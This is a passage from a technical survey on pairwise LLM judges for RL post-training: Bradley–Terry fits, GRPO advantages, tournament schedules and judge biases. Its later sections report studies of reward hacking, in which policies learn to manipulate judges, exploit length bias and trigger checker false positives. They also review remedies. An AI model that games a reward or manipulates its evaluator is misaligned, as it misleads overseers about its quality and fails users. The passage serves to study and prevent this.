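| Share of opponents beaten in most comparisons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third rule puts C first because it gives C's one win over A as much weight as four comparisons with B. The fourth produces no update because the preferences form a cycle. Dividing wins by comparisons gives nearly the same rewards as the Bradley–Terry fit, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

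Nine verdicts are also too few to establish the order. The standard error of the gap between A and C is about 1.2, well above the fitted gap of 0.68. Within one standard error of the fitted gap, A's probability of beating C ranges from 0.38 to 0.87.

### When the fit changes nothing

At the unpenalised maximum, each response's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. If n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, then

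Σ_j n_ij σ(s_i − s_j) = wins of i.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons n, dividing both sides by n(G − 1) shows that a response's average fitted win probability equals its raw win rate, so the developer could have skipped the fit. Adding the penalty moves every reward towards 0.5 but keeps the order, and GRPO undoes most of this shrinkage when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The same argument applies to soft labels, where the average fitted probability equals the average soft label.

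The Bradley–Terry fit matters when responses have faced different opponents. Suppose the judge compares the four sky responses only in the pairs A and B, A and D, and C and D. B wins 25 per cent of the time against A, the best response, while C wins 75 per cent against D, the worst. Raw win rates therefore put C far above B, although B is slightly better. With enough verdicts, the fit recovers the correct order, because it places B 1.1 below A, D 2.4 below A, and C 1.1 above D, which is about 1.3 below A.

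However, this indirect evidence is weak. The estimated gap between B and C adds up the errors of three other gaps, and with the same number of verdicts per pair, its variance is about six times that of a direct comparison. Using indirect evidence removes the unfairness of an uneven schedule but can't replace the missing verdicts.

### Probabilities, log probabilities and verdicts

Suppose the fit gives the sky responses their true scores. The developer still has to choose what to average. The table shows the GRPO advantages for three choices: the majority verdict on each pair, the win probability and its logarithm.

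| Response | Majority verdict | Win probability | Log win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| C | −0.45 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| D | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.56 |

Majority verdicts give evenly spaced ranks, so they separate B and C as far as any other adjacent pair. Win probabilities keep the two close together. Log probabilities put more weight on near-certain losses, since a fall from 0.08 to 0.04 lowers the reward as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. This lowers D the most and makes C's advantage slightly positive.

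None of these choices helps when all the responses in a group are nearly tied, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation inflates small gaps in win probability as it does small gaps in scores. To preserve the size of those gaps, a developer has to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

### Raw win rates

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tested raw win rates as rewards for a text-to-image model. For each prompt, the model produced eight images, a judge model compared every pair, and each image's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. GRPO then normalised these rewards as usual. Each pair was compared once, so a Bradley–Terry fit would have ranked the images in the same order.

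Judging all pairs takes 28 calls for a group of eight images and 120 for a group of 16, compared with 8 and 16 calls for scoring each image separately. Time grew by a smaller factor than the number of calls because the judge ran many comparisons in parallel. Computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with eight images per group, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with 16. These call counts cover each pair in only one order, so any order effects would have entered the win rates as noise or bias.

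On UniGenBench, a 600-prompt benchmark introduced in the same paper, the starting model scored 61.30. Training on scores from the UnifiedReward reward model raised this to 63.62, and training on win rates from the pairwise judge raised it to 69.46. These two runs differ in both the judge and the form of the reward, so Wang and colleagues added a run to separate the two effects. It converted UnifiedReward's scores to win rates by counting how many other images each image outscored, and it reached 64.32.

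The conversion therefore accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points, and the different judge for the other 5.14. On GenEval, a second benchmark, the conversion added 0.85 points and the judge a further 2.40. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the conversion the key to stability. They point to the generated images, which drifted towards an unnaturally dark style when the model was trained on the raw scores. The conversion largely stopped this drift.

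If no two scores are equal, win rates computed from the scores are evenly spaced ranks, so the extra run is also relevant to Choi and colleagues' finding that ranks train faster than normalised scores. In their comparison, the rank-based rule took longer steps. In the extra run, GRPO normalised both kinds of reward, so the advantages had the same mean square. Ranks still did better, but only slightly, and in a different kind of model.

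In another run, the experimenters reversed each pairwise verdict with probability 0.1. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, a loss of about a fifth of the gain over the starting model. Symmetric flips shrink the differences between rewards, but GRPO largely undoes this when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the harm should come mostly from the added variance.

### Tournaments

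The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, which is a problem when each response is a long document or a record of many actions. Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons by using earlier results to choose which responses to compare next.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five schedules for pairing attempts when training an agent to plan journeys. The agent produced eight attempts per query, and the judge scored each pair in both orders and added the two results. In the anchor design, every attempt faces one reference attempt, which the policy generates by always choosing its most likely next token. The Swiss design pairs attempts with similar records for a fixed number of rounds. Double elimination removes an attempt after two losses. The seeded knock-out first ranks the attempts against the anchor, then draws a bracket that pairs the strongest with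 the weakest.

The table gives the average win rate of the trained agents against reference answers from commercial models. The agent's win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4 per cent.

| Schedule | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knock-out | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

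The seeded knock-out nearly matched the all-pairs schedule with half as many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues treat the all-pairs result as an upper bound, yet the knock-out beat it on two of the five kinds of task, so differences of a few points must be due to chance. With 250 test queries, sampling error alone is about three points. The experiment shows that comparisons can be cut substantially without an obvious loss, but it doesn't reliably rank the schedules.

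All five designs turn the final order into evenly spaced ranks. A knock-out therefore ignores both how convincing each win was and how many wins separated neighbours in the final order. One error can also decide the result. If A meets D and B meets C in the first round of a knock-out between the sky responses, A wins only 70 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used the seeded knock-out for their main results, with 16 attempts per query for journey planning and eight for research reports. The win rate on journey planning was 41.8 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for GRPO with separate scores. On research reports, counting only attempts that produced a valid answer, it was 64.3 per cent, compared with 25.2 per cent for GRPO. The agent trained with the knock-out produced a valid report 99 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the GRPO agent.

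These gaps are too large to attribute to the tournament alone. The pairwise judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, whereas GRPO's judge read only the answer. The model that judged the tournaments was also one of the two evaluators. In a run with only two attempts per query, where ranks and normalised scores both produce advantages of +1 and −1, the agent still reached 20.8 per cent, above GRPO's 16.4. That lead probably comes from what the judge saw and how it compared the attempts.

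In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tournament instead of seeding it. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter language model, wrote eight research reports per question. In the simpler version, the judge compared them in a randomly drawn knockout of seven matches, and each win earned one point. Each report's reward was its total points after M tournaments, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In a single tournament, the champion earns three points and the four reports that lose in the first round earn none, however good they are.

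Yang and colleagues measured each method's cost and the quality of the policy it trained on a benchmark of research reports. The table covers the first pass over the training data. The row for separate scores averages five methods.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 11 | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 | 42.4 |
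| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 |

The score rises with M up to three tournaments and then drops by six points, even though repeating a tournament should make the rewards less noisy and so raise the score. The order changes after the second pass, when the scores are 50.2, 53.0, 47.8 and 55.0 for one to four tournaments, and 53.8 for eight. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best design changes as the policy improves. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences could also be due to results varying by several points between runs.

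The paper reports a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline. This is the gap between the best of ten tournament designs (55.09) and one run on all pairs (50.57), although another baseline scored 50.71. The ten designs averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above all pairs, and their average lead after the first pass was 0.9 points. A different judge rated all four of the tournament policies it evaluated (38.6 to 43.1) above the all-pairs policy (35.5). On medical questions, however, three of four tournament policies scored below the all-pairs policy.

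Comparisons worked better than separate scores in most of these tests, but training took much longer. The evidence for using tournaments instead of comparing all pairs is mainly that they need fewer judge calls.

A developer could also fit a Bradley–Terry model to the tournament's matches, which would account for whether a report lost to the eventual champion or a weak opponent. After a single knock-out the champion is undefeated, so the penalty would determine the size of every gap. With several random draws, each report usually has some wins and some losses, so the verdicts influence the scores more. Neither tournament paper tried this.

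### A weighted fit for software agents

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, fit a Bradley–Terry model within each group. They trained agents to fix software bugs. Automatic tests give a reward of 1 for a working fix and 0 for a failure, so when all eight attempts at a task fail, the policy gets no signal. To distinguish the failures, the policy itself compares them and judges which made more progress.

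For each pair, the policy picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. These ratings become weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the log-likelihood, so a strong preference counts as three separate wins. A penalty keeps the scores finite. This weighting confuses the size of a difference with the judge's confidence in it, because a judge can be sure of a small difference or unsure about a large one.

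In groups of up to four failures, every pair is compared. Larger groups follow a Swiss schedule, which uses 20 comparisons instead of 28 for eight failures. In a group of eight, each attempt is compared with only five of the other seven, and the schedule favours opponents with a similar record. A Bradley–Terry fit should improve on counting wins here, because the strongest attempts face the hardest opponents.

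Wu and colleagues compute the reward from the fitted scores rather than from win probabilities. They standardise the scores within the group, set those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero, and rescale the rest so that the largest bonus or deduction is 0.15. In the worked example, A would receive +0.15, B nothing and C −0.15. Scores a tenth as large would produce the same bonuses and deductions, so the reward does not reflect the overall size of the gaps between scores. When only two attempts fail, a single slight preference between them is enough to give one +0.15 and the other −0.15.

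The cap limits the damage from such verdicts. A working repair still earns at least 0.85 more than any failure. The training rule subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the method raised the share of successful repairs from 31.0 to 33.2 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. After longer training, the figures were 32.1 and 34.7 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4 to 35.5 per cent. The reported standard deviations, between 0.5 and 1.7 points, come from repeated tests of each trained model and don't include variation between training runs. The comparisons made training about 20 per cent slower.

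Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9 per cent, no better than the tests alone, so the content of the verdicts matters. But during training, the judge saw a correct repair for each task, which the agent never saw. The gain may therefore come from the information in those repairs rather than from the policy's own judgement.

Wu and colleagues also compared the policy's verdicts with those of a larger model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by the F1 score, was generally around 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. If both judges erred independently and at the same rate, 65 per cent agreement would imply an error rate of about 23 per cent for each. If the larger model was always right, the policy's error rate would be 35 per cent. The calculation for a single pair showed that a signal this noisy can still help.

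In preliminary trials, Wu and colleagues saw no clear improvement from having the judge grade all the failures together from 1 to 5 or check each attempt against a list of criteria. They didn't tune either alternative, so the trials are weak evidence for pairwise comparison. The trials provide no evidence for the Bradley–Terry fit, which Wu and colleagues also didn't compare with simple win counts. An experimenter could isolate the fit's effect by recording one set of verdicts per group and training three policies on them: one on win counts, one on fitted win probabilities and one on fitted probabilities without the preference strengths. Neither this study nor the three on win rates and tournaments includes such a test.

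### Several judges

When several language models judge the same group, the fit can also estimate how much to trust each of them. One way is to give judge k a reliability γ_k and set the probability that it prefers i to j to

σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)).

A judge with γ_k = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large γ_k nearly always follows the shared scores. Doubling every reliability and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by making the reliabilities average 1. A group of eight responses contains too few verdicts to estimate the reliabilities, so the developer has to estimate them from many prompts.

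Suppose a judge with reliability 2 prefers A to B, and one with reliability 0.5 prefers B to A. A simple vote is tied, but the likelihood is highest when A's score is 0.86 above B's, which gives A a win probability of 0.70. Unlike the fit with equal weights, this fit changes the rewards even when every judge has compared every pair.

Soft labels fit into the same formula. If q is a judge's stated probability that i is better, the pair contributes

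q log σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)) + (1 − q) log[1 − σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j))].

This partly corrects for poor calibration. If a judge's log-odds are always twice as large as they should be, the fit can set that judge's reliability to 2 and leave the scores correct. But a high reliability also gives the judge more influence when it disagrees with the others. The fit doesn't distinguish a judge that detects differences clearly from one that exaggerates them, so it can give an overconfident judge more influence.

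### Cycles and mixed tastes

A Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, which assumes that all verdicts are noisy readings of a single order. This assumption fails when readers have different tastes. Suppose a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Even with unlimited data, the model will give the three responses equal scores and every pair a win probability of 0.5, which is wrong for all three pairs.

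*Voting with the Graph* removes such cycles from a judge's comparisons, and found them in up to 6.7 per cent of samples. In the worked example, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps C's single win over A, which lowers A's fitted win probability over C to 0.66. Dropping that win would break the cycle and raise the probability to 0.90. That is the right correction if the verdict was a mistake, but if it came from a reader with a different taste, removing it overstates the preference for A.

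Mixed tastes can also cause errors without a cycle. If 60 per cent of readers rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this, because if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.69. The unpenalised fit gives 0.57 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.63 for A against C.

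This misfit doesn't change the rewards if the judge compares every pair equally often, because the errors cancel in the averages and A's reward is exactly 0.6. The errors don't cancel if the judge skips some pairs. For example, if the judge never compares A with C, the model estimates A's probability of beating C as 0.69, and A's reward rises to 0.65. Skipping comparisons therefore relies on the assumption that a single ranking underlies the verdicts.

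A more flexible model could represent both groups of readers, but the developer would still need one reward per response. Averaging here favours A over B, although 40 per cent of readers rank A last and none rank B last. A better fit can't establish whether that is desirable, because the answer depends on how preferences should be combined.

### A reward that depends on the rest of the group

A win rate measures how a response compares with the other responses in the group, so its meaning changes as the policy changes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* raises the objection that such rewards alter what GRPO optimises. If P(y beats y′) is the judge's win probability, the average reward of response y is

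W(y, π) = E[P(y beats y′)], with y′ drawn from the current policy π.

Training therefore favours responses that beat the current policy's typical output. The average of W over the policy's own responses is always 0.5, so the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues make the same point about tournament rewards and track training with a separate benchmark.

A style can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. In the earlier example of two styles for explaining the sky, the plain explanation always scores 0.50, while the analogy scores 0.51 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. Raw win rates favour the analogy in groups of any size, even without GRPO's division. Win probabilities from a correct Bradley–Terry model avoid this mistake. A lead of 0.01 gives a win probability of 0.502 and a deficit of 0.50 gives 0.38, so the analogy averages 0.45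 against the plain explanation, and training favours the plain explanation.

Win probabilities can still favour the riskier style when the gaps are large. Suppose the analogy beats the plain version by 2 points six times in ten and loses by 8 the rest of the time. Its average score is 2 points lower, but its average win probability is 0.53, because losing by 8 gives nearly the same win probability as losing by 4. A developer who cares about rare but serious failures would need a reward that keeps growing with the gap, such as the fitted score itself, although comparisons estimate large gaps least accurately.

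With cyclic preferences, the style that earns the highest rewards can keep changing during training. If readers prefer style B to C, A to B and C to A, a policy that mostly writes in style C gets the highest rewards for B. Once it switches to B, A earns the highest rewards, and once it switches to A, C does. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can slow or limit this cycling. A reward model with one fixed score per response can't cause it, because its scores don't depend on what the policy currently writes.

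## Repeated judge errors that smoothing leaves in place

Label smoothing, soft labels and Bradley–Terry fits deal with errors that vary from one verdict to the next. If many verdicts share the same error, the policy learns it along with the true preferences. The problem grows during training as the policy produces more of the responses that the judge overrates.

### Why the standard remedies miss a shared bias

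The earlier judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response, so C, the long-winded explanation of the blue sky, beats B with probability 0.57 instead of 0.45. Averaging more verdicts doesn't remove this bias, and neither does using the judge's exact probability, 0.57, as a soft label. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the label to 0.56, which still favours the wrong response. Robust DPO with the same ε raises it to 0.59, which strengthens the error.

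A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't help either. If the judge adds a bonus b_i to each response, it prefers i to j with probability

σ((s_i + b_i) − (s_j + b_j)).

The biased verdicts follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores s_i + b_i, so the model fits them perfectly, and the developer sees no misfit or extra cycles that would reveal the bias. With these scores as rewards, Dr. GRPO gives C an advantage of +0.28 and B an advantage of −0.03. Without the bonus, C would get −0.10 and B would get +0.10.

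Fitted scores often depend on length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between response length and the scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. Part of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated length from quality by rewriting pairs of responses that people had already judged. They gave the worse response a misleading feature, such as extra length, and removed that feature from the better one. They then measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. For length, it was 11 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31 per cent for o4-mini and 66 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For seven reward models it ranged from 13 to 38 per cent.

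Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, but they averaged over all kinds of pairs. In this test, length always favored the wrong answer. The rewriting may also have made some pairs harder to judge, so the feature may not explain every lost verdict.

### The policy moves towards the error

The policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference policy writes explanations like B and C equally often, and β is 0.1. With the true scores, training reduces the share of long-winded explanations from 50 to 12 per cent. With the biased judge, it raises the share to 95 per cent. The bias changes the judge's verdicts by 12 percentage points, but it changes the trained policy's share of long-winded explanations by 83. Random flips with ε below one half would not have this effect.

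The judge's error rate also changes during training. At the start, half of all pairs contain one explanation of each kind, so the length bonus affects half of the verdicts. By the end, only about a tenth of pairs are mixed. A developer who measured the bias on the policy's current pairs would therefore see it shrink, even though the policy had almost completely adopted it.

When answers are either right or wrong, the error rate can rise instead. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of ordinary wrong ones, but 90 per cent of wrong answers with a certain feature. If 1 per cent of wrong answers have the feature, the false-positive rate is about 6 per cent. The rate rises to about 48 per cent if half of wrong answers have the feature, and to 90 per cent if all do.

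The correction formulas for known error rates can't fix this because they use only the verdict. The judge accepts wrong answers with the feature as often as correct ones, so both receive the same average reward. Updating the rates during training doesn't help either, because the divisor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is zero once the false-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-negative rate is 0.1.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely a policy can follow a length bias. Four training runs used a learned reward that favoured short responses, each with a different amount of correction for this preference. Responses became 35 per cent shorter with no correction, changed in length by −4 and +13 per cent with the two intermediate corrections, and became 34 per cent longer with the strongest. The paper treats both extremes as exploitation of the reward, so a correction can also create the opposite bias.

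*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, reports that the judges used in training preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Tests and corrections before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this preference, so the team monitored output length and adjusted the reward during training.

### Reasoning judges and a gold standard

In reward hacking, a policy earns higher rewards without writing better responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring can prevent it. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold standard and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

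The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

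Liu and colleagues already used soft rewards, averaging the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities. A policy therefore could not have been exploiting the rounding or random choice of a single score.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Its reward from the training judge kept rising, usually to the maximum of 9, while its score from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

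Policies trained with the main reasoning judges kept receiving higher scores from the gold judge. The table shows these outcomes alongside each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Outcome of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
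| Reasoning, 8B, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of responses didn't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest led to high gold scores. The amount of reasoning mattered more. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse hacking than one that wrote 200, and neither did as well as the judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

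But the high scores didn't mean that the policies had become more helpful. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In more than 100 examples, the policy followed the same strategy of writing text designed to manipulate the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The gold judge still gave high scores to outputs that used this strategy, even after several changes to its instructions that targeted it.

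Other evaluators made the same mistake. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy won about 90 per cent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge, so they probably shared its weaknesses. An evaluator with the same weaknesses as the training judge can't be used to show that a policy has exploited them.

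Comparing responses in pairs didn't solve the problem. In another run, the reward was a response's win rate against the rest of its group, and the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8 per cent of test pairs. The policy again learned to manipulate the judge, and this time it scored highly on Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts as well as on creative writing. Training took about six times as long as with separate scores. A Bradley–Terry fit to these comparisons would have ranked the responses in the same order.

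### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

The same distinction between random and repeated errors explains apparently conflicting results for tasks with checkable answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment it cites, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent.

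Wrong labels do more damage when they match mistakes that the model already makes. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' forward correction failed on these labels even when it used the true error rates.

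The correction fails because the checker doesn't treat all wrong answers alike. If the answer key contains a mistake that the model often makes, the checker always accepts that mistake and rejects the correct answer. An average error rate doesn't show which questions are affected. If the key instead contained a random wrong number, the model would rarely produce it, so most groups of answers would receive no rewards and cause no update. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

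False positives are the most dangerous errors when a policy can learn to cause them. GRPO strongly reinforces the only accepted response in a group, whether or not it is correct. If the policy solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts but triggers a false positive five times, training reinforces false positives more often than correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe two typical outcomes, in which progress can stop while the reward continues to rise, or the policy can collapse into producing little except the responses that trigger the error. In controlled arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues (2026), one type of false positive reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, while another held it at 64.3 per cent. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The policy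 didn't learn to exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time.

Not every systematic error leads to this. In another experiment in the review, faulty software tests accepted some wrong programs, but the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. When researchers added eight biases to a judge, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

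Most studies measure judges' error rates on a fixed set of outputs, so there is less direct evidence on how those rates change during training. One exception used a weak judge to check medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria the judge newly marked as met, the share that were actually unmet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

### Errors that do little harm

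Some reward errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how a policy gradient moves probability between responses. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no features, each response y has a score z_y that determines its probability, and this score changes at the rate

dz_y/dt = π(y) · [r(y) − average reward].

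An incorrect reward is usually harmless if it is below the average reward, because training then makes that response less likely. The exception is a response that should have received the highest reward. An error also matters little when the response's probability, π(y), is close to zero. For example, a judge that overrates 5,000-word answers does little harm while the policy almost never produces them.

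Errors that are harmless for this second reason may not stay harmless. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors have little effect over a limited training time, but the initial probability has to be exponentially smaller for the result to cover a longer time. In the judge experiments, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies needed a long time to find the successful strategy.

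An error can even speed up training. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The score of the excellent response rises at a rate of 0.016 and that of the mediocre one at 0.284, over 17 times as fast. The policy soon produces mostly mediocre responses. The excellent one then has only a small advantage and a tiny probability, so its score rises slowly. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its score falls slightly and the policy moves directly towards the excellent one.

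The theory covers a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt set two requirements for the response. One reward gave half credit for meeting only one requirement, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, the half-credit reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the two requirements were about equally easy, both rewards worked well.

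These results help explain why ranking accuracy is a poor guide to training. Ranking accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which a reward model puts the better response first. It counts every misordered pair equally, including pairs of responses that the policy would never produce, and it doesn't reflect the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement using another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

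They then stopped counting errors where the losing responses scored below the policy's average reward. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation still didn't exceed 0.4. The ground-truth model could also share a bias with some of the 13 reward models, in which case a policy that exploited that bias would appear to have improved. However, the patterns were similar with a GPT model as the judge.

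### Remedies for bias

The most direct remedy is to remove the cause of the bias from the comparison. Showing the judge each pair in both orders nearly cancels position bias, but it doesn't reduce length bias, because the same response is longer in either order.

Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, n judges are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent votes, so this result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent votes. Methods that account for the correlation beat majority voting on most benchmarks in one study but closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting in another. Neither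 study tested the effect on reinforcement learning.

Developers can also train the judge to ignore misleading features. Zhou and colleagues added losing responses to the training data that contained errors but had features such as length or a confident tone. For a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct verdicts that a misleading feature could overturn fell from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent. Similar training without the added examples reduced it only to 20.7 per cent. For a reward model based on the same language model, the share was 12.2 per cent with the added examples and 33.3 per cent after ordinary training.

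Both judges may now be biased in the opposite direction. A neutral judge should be about equally accurate with and without the misleading feature, but the reward model was right on 80.5 per cent of the altered pairs and only 75.5 per cent of the originals. The feature had always appeared on a losing response in the added training examples, so the judge may have learned to penalize it. The altered pairs may instead have been easier, because Zhou and colleagues had removed those where the better response was no longer clear. They tested the judges on benchmarks but didn't use them to train policies.

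Penalising the bias in the reward is simpler, but the policy may then exploit something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The responses became shorter but overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The experiment used four random seeds for each setting.

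Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature. They recommend measuring several features, such as length, confidence and flattery, in responses from policies already optimised against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias.

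*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) updates the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their rewards, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one penalty. A second language model checks every response against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

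They tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing, using a Bradley–Terry reward model for each task and separate benchmarks to measure quality. The table gives the benchmark scores at their peak and after 200 training steps.

| Task | Training reward | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
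| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while quality fell, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties slowed this decline and raised peak quality. The same language model proposed the penalties and scored the main counselling results, which could have favoured the method. But with Kimi K3 as the evaluator, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, so the advantage didn't depend on using the same model for both tasks.

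Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself by retraining it on the original 30,000 or so preference pairs plus about 15,000 new ones created from the discovered habits. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it again, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs (78.5 and 78.6 per cent), so accuracy again did not reveal the problem. One round of new data was therefore not enough, although the new labels came from the original reward model and the list of penalties, not from people.

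Fresh human labels on the policy's current responses could reveal errors that all the judge models share. In the sky example, the biased judge prefers C to B 57 per cent of the time, and people do so 45 per cent of the time. With about 65 human verdicts on pairs like this, the difference would be two standard errors. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would not reveal it. People may share some of the bias, and the developer still has to know which pairs to compare.

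The closest measurements come from tasks with correct answers. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. When they used the perfect checker every ten steps, progress was delayed instead of permanently halted, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy continued to produce the responses that triggered the error. Gupta and Joshi cite another study, in which a model supplied its own labels for all but 20 per cent of the problems, which had correct labels. The correct labels prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
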